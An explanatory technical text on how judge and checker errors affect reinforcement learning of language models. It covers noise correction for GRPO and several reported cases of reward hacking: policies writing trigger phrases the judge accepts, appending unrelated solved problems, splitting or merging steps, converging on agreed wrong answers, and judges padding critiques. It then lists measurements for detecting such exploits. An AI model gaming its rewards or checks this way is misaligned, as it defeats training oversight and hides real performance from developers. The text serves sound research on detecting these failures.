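A well-calibrated judge still gives some wrong verdicts. If it misreads a sum now and then, the mistakes tend to average out over many solutions, and training mainly gets slower. But if it accepts every solution that contains a certain phrase, the policy can learn to write the phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the checkers and judges that supply rewards, and concluded that whether the errors are random or systematic matters more than how often the judge is wrong.

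### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, regardless of what the solution looks like. If the correct reward $r^*$ is 1 or 0, the judge's verdict $\tilde r$ has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=a(1-r^*)+(1-b)\,r^*=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*.$$

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out what this does to the advantage. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$, the average verdict is $a+(1-a-b)p$. Subtracting this baseline removes $a$:

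$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=(1-a-b)(r^*-p).$$

With $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.2, the expected advantage is 0.7 times what it should be. In the marble group, A and D get an expected reward of 0.8, and B and C get 0.1. The mean is 0.45, so Dr. GRPO's advantages are ±0.35 instead of ±0.5. If $a+b$ equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if it exceeds 1, they train the policy in the wrong direction.

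Individual groups vary a lot around this average. The judge gets all four marble verdicts right only 52 per cent of the time. A group of eight wrong solutions should give no update, but the judge accepts at least one of them 57 per cent of the time. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that solution an advantage of +2.65. These updates cancel over many samples only because every wrong solution has the same chance of acceptance.

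GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change as well. The expected update shrinks by

$$(1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}},\qquad m=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

For the same judge, this factor is 0.70 on a problem that the policy solves half the time, 0.59 on one it solves one time in eight, and 0.31 on one it solves one time in fifty. On the hardest problems, most of the variation in the verdicts is noise, so dividing by that variation removes most of the signal.

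### Correcting for the error rates

A builder who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo the average effect by replacing each verdict with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Here an acceptance becomes 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.14. Right solutions then average 1 and wrong ones 0.

If the builder uses the same two rates for every problem, as El Mansouri and colleagues did, the correction under Dr. GRPO only divides every advantage by 0.7, because subtracting the baseline cancels the shift. A builder could get the same effect by multiplying the learning rate by 1.43 and dividing the penalty for drifting from the reference model by 1.43.

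Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the whole correction. The researchers therefore estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise, by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part expected from the judge's errors. This estimate is rough in small groups. When the judge accepts one solution in eight, the method raises that solution's advantage from +2.65 to +4.85, even if the acceptance was a mistake.

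To measure the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Policy | Reward model | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Dr. GRPO | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | Dr. GRPO | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Dr. GRPO | 64.0 | 68.5 |
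| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | Dr. GRPO | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GRPO | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | GRPO | 72.4 | 75.2 |

On programming problems, the correction added 1.5 points for the Qwen policy and 0.1 for the Llama policy.

All the differences favor the correction, but they are weak evidence that it works for the stated reason. The researchers also ran GRPO with corrected rewards and the ordinary standard deviation, which gives the same advantages as no correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 with the other. The 3.7-point drop between two equivalent methods is larger than most of the gains in the table.

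In a test with artificial errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the Llama policy trained with the correction reached 71.0 per cent, while the same policy trained on error-free rewards reached 65.7 per cent. Recovering the error-free signal can't explain why the corrected policy did better than the one trained on that signal. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularization, but larger updates could also explain the gain.

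### How much random error training tolerates

Some policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 per cent, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

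Training longer doesn't always make up for wrong verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model, a noisy reward lowers final accuracy, because the weaker signal balances the penalty sooner.

The factor $1-a-b$ also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though they may not be equally harmful. Rad and colleagues trained policies on programming problems with a factor of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. This difference matters for judges because they often accept too many wrong answers. On MATH500, one language-model judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, giving a factor of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right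 ones, giving a factor of 0.90.

Corrections based on average error rates can fail when the errors follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang trained a policy using the model's own wrong answers as reference answers, and a related correction didn't help even when they supplied the true error rates. A judge built from the same model as the policy may produce this kind of error, since it is likely to overlook the mistakes the policy tends to make.

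### What has to hold for steps

These results all assume a single right-or-wrong reward for the whole solution. They apply to individual steps only if all sound steps are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong steps are equally likely to be accepted, regardless of position, length or wording. Judges that mark all the steps in one critique violate this condition when one "incorrect" verdict makes the next more likely, as Khalifa and colleagues observed.

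The reward must also depend linearly on the verdicts. CAPO's reward does, because it subtracts a fixed penalty for each step that the judge rejects. With a penalty of 1 and error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the expected reward gap between a sound step and a wrong step in the same solution shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The outcome reward doesn't shrink, because it comes from the answer key, so the judge's errors reduce the penalty's weight relative to the outcome reward by 30%.

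Locating the first error isn't linear in the step verdicts, because the judge has to accept B's three sound steps and then reject the false division. If its errors are independent, it does this 0.8³ × 0.9 = 46 per cent of the time and reports an error too early 49 per cent of the time. The risk of a false alarm grows with every sound step before the mistake, so random errors penalize long correct openings most.

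When the conditions roughly hold, the factor is a convenient way to compare voting rules. In the earlier example with independent critiques, a single critique caught 80 per cent of the wrong steps and flagged 15 per cent of the sound ones, so its factor is 0.65. With four critiques, the factor is 0.86 if a step is penalized when at least two flag it, and 0.52 if one flag is enough.

### Errors that the policy can cause

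In another experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the checker didn't have the flaw. When the checker instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

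The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy wrote it before training. A judge with a low error rate on ordinary solutions can therefore still be unsafe if the policy occasionally writes something the judge nearly always accepts, because GRPO will make it more common.

Policies find such triggers in real judges too. One policy ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its responses, because the judge accepted it. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A correction for random errors would make this worse, because it increases the reward for every acceptance, including those the policy has learned to trigger.

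A builder can train the judge to reject known triggers. In one study, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. But a new search found other triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

### Three ways to exploit a step judge

*ScalePRM* describes three ways in which a policy exploited its judges. Each takes advantage of a different part of the reward.

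The simplest reward was the judge's overall verdict on whatever the policy wrote. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add an unrelated problem and solve that correctly. In one example, when asked how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The judge gave the response a reward of 1.

With the two judges that mark steps, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. With a judge that gives only an overall verdict, training looked normal until about update 400 and then collapsed. Multiplying the reward by a format check blocks the exploit. The check equals 1 only if the response contains exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. It doesn't make the judge any better at identifying which problem a calculation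 belongs to.

**Splitting work into trivial steps.** Another reward was 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times the overall verdict. Solution B, with 4 of its 5 steps correct, gets 0.32. If the policy splits the four correct steps into nine smaller ones, the false division is only one step in ten, and the reward rises to 0.36 even though the answer is still 20 per cent. If the other three solutions in the group are unsplit copies of B, GRPO gives the split version an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

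The number of steps and the reward rose together during training. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with separate steps for things like stating that a number is written in base *b*.

The selective scheme led to even more steps, although its formula doesn't include the share of correct steps. *ScalePRM* attributes this to the judge, which found few of the errors in long solutions, so the scheme had few verdicts it could use to cancel misdirected advantages. CAPO's policy also wrote many simple steps when the penalty was too heavy.

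*ScalePRM* recommends a penalty on the number of steps. A builder could also subtract a fixed amount for each wrong step instead of using the share. B would then lose the same amount whether it had five steps or ten, but the policy could reduce the penalty by merging two wrong steps into one.

The global step-reward scheme divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step earns 0.2 in a five-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. The policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

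When a whole solution was written as one step, *ScalePRM*'s judge split it into parts and usually marked the first part as correct. The reward used that verdict for the whole step, though a careful judge would reject the step if it contained an error. Solution B, for example, has a total step reward of 0.6 when written as five steps, but would get +1 as a single step because its opening sum is right.

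This happened in runs without a step penalty. Here, the penalty would have to discourage too few steps rather than too many. Dividing by a constant instead of by $K$ removes the advantage of a small $K$. Rejecting any critique whose number of verdicts differs from the number of steps would also help.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found similar behavior with other PRMs. When a supervised PRM provided the reward, the policy eventually wrote empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. With a PRM trained without step labels, exploitation began substantially later, and the policy then wrote each solution as a single step.

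### Agreement among the policy's own answers

A builder without an answer key or a judge might reward each solution for matching the most common answer in its group. In the marble group, 25 appears twice and the other answers once each, so the rewards would be correct. But if the four answers were 20, 20, 32 and 25, both solutions with the answer 20 would get +1, and the only correct solution, with the answer 25, would get −1.

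*ScalePRM* tested this reward with 16 solutions per problem. At first the policy improved about as much as it did when trained with the answer key. After about 150 updates it collapsed, having learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

The reward can look accurate at the start even if the most common answer is usually wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers varied so much that few of them matched the most common answer when it was also wrong. More of them match it as the policy's answers become more alike, and the reward becomes less accurate. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates while the average reward kept rising.

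*ScalePRM* also used majority votes to label its judge's training data, and that worked well. Those votes came from a fixed model before the policy's training began, so the policy couldn't influence them. When the policy's own answers are the votes, the policy can raise its reward just by making its answers agree.

### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

Suppose a judge rejects step 4 of B because "64 divided by 16 is 3, so the fraction is 1/3". The verdict is right and the reward is 0, the same as if the judge had done the division correctly. But a judge that reasons this way may give the wrong verdict on the next division.

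Training a judge only on its verdicts can reinforce flawed critiques that reach the right verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that when judges correctly picked the better of two responses, their critiques were flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7B model trained as a judge. Models that solved mathematics problems correctly seldom used invalid reasoning. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers, since a judge choosing between two responses can often guess right. A verdict on a step also has only two possible values, so step judges probably have the same problem, though the paper didn't test them.

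The researchers therefore rewarded the content of the critique as well. A language model extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human critique of the same responses, and measures how well they match. The judge's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda\,c & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

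where $c$ is 1 if the match exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critique. Comparing with a human critique was more reliable than asking a model whether the critique was sound. On 49 labeled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92 per cent of the time with the comparison and 73 per cent without it.

Most training data has no human critiques, so the researchers trained another model on the examples with critiques to predict the reward. This model stayed accurate only if they kept updating it as the judge changed. In the 7B experiment, rewarding the critiques raised the average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4. The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.

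The judge learned to exploit this reward too. When the reward measured only how many of the human arguments a critique covered, the judge wrote as many arguments as it could. A measure that also accounted for irrelevant arguments worked for longer, but eventually the judge began repeating the same point. Its critiques became very long, and the critique reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

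*EnGRICH* uses a more detailed comparison. One model lists the key points that a good critique should make, and another marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

For step 4 of B, the key points might be that the division is wrong, that 64 divided by 16 is 4, and that the fraction should be 1/4. The critique above gets the first point right and the other two wrong, so it scores 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. A critique with only the first point would score 0.5, so a false explanation lowers the score more than a missing one.

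With a 12B judge, rewarding these scores reduced the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8 to 17.1 per cent. The full method's benchmark average was 70.3, compared with 67.4 for a judge trained only on verdicts. On an instruction-following test, a policy's score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 after training with *EnGRICH*'s judge, but fell to 83.7 with the judge trained only on verdicts.

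Both methods judge pairs of responses to general requests, so their results are indirect evidence for step rewards. Calculations may be easier to supervise this way because a program can check whether a critique gives the correct value for the step it rejects.

### What to log during training

The exploits above all raised the reward, so the reward curve alone would have looked like success. These measurements can reveal the problem:

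| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and true accuracy on the same solutions | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the judge |
| Number of steps per solution | Steady growth, or a fall toward one | Splitting or merging steps |
| Number of tokens per solution | Growth without better accuracy, or a fall toward zero | Padding or empty responses |
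| Share of parse failures | A rise | Appended text, or critiques that end without a verdict |
| Agreement with a second judge | A fall | The policy has found a weakness of the first judge |

When an answer key exists, researchers can compare reward with accuracy at every update. The policy in *ScalePRM* reached the maximum reward in as few as 50 updates, so a check every few hundred updates would have come too late.

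Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the policy's own output, at the start and end of training. A sample of 100 sound steps and 100 wrong ones is enough to estimate $1-a-b$ with a standard error of about 0.05, if the true rates are near 0.1 and 0.2. A rise in false acceptances is more worrying than a rise in false rejections. Like calibration, these rates can drift as the policy changes. In one study outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing them became stronger.

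The builder should log the number of steps and the number of tokens separately, because when the policy merges its steps, the step count falls but the solution may stay just as long. The builder should also count solutions that fail the format check separately from critiques without a usable verdict, because the first usually indicates a problem with the policy and the second a problem with the judge.

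The second judge should come from a different model family and have no influence on the reward, so that training doesn't teach the policy to exploit it directly. If agreement between the judges falls, some of the disputed solutions are worth reading. Steady agreement is less informative, because judges from different developers share many errors. One way to test for a weakness that both judges might share is to reword some solutions without changing their reasoning and score them again. When Tiwari and colleagues did this with a policy trained on a PRM's scores, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared.
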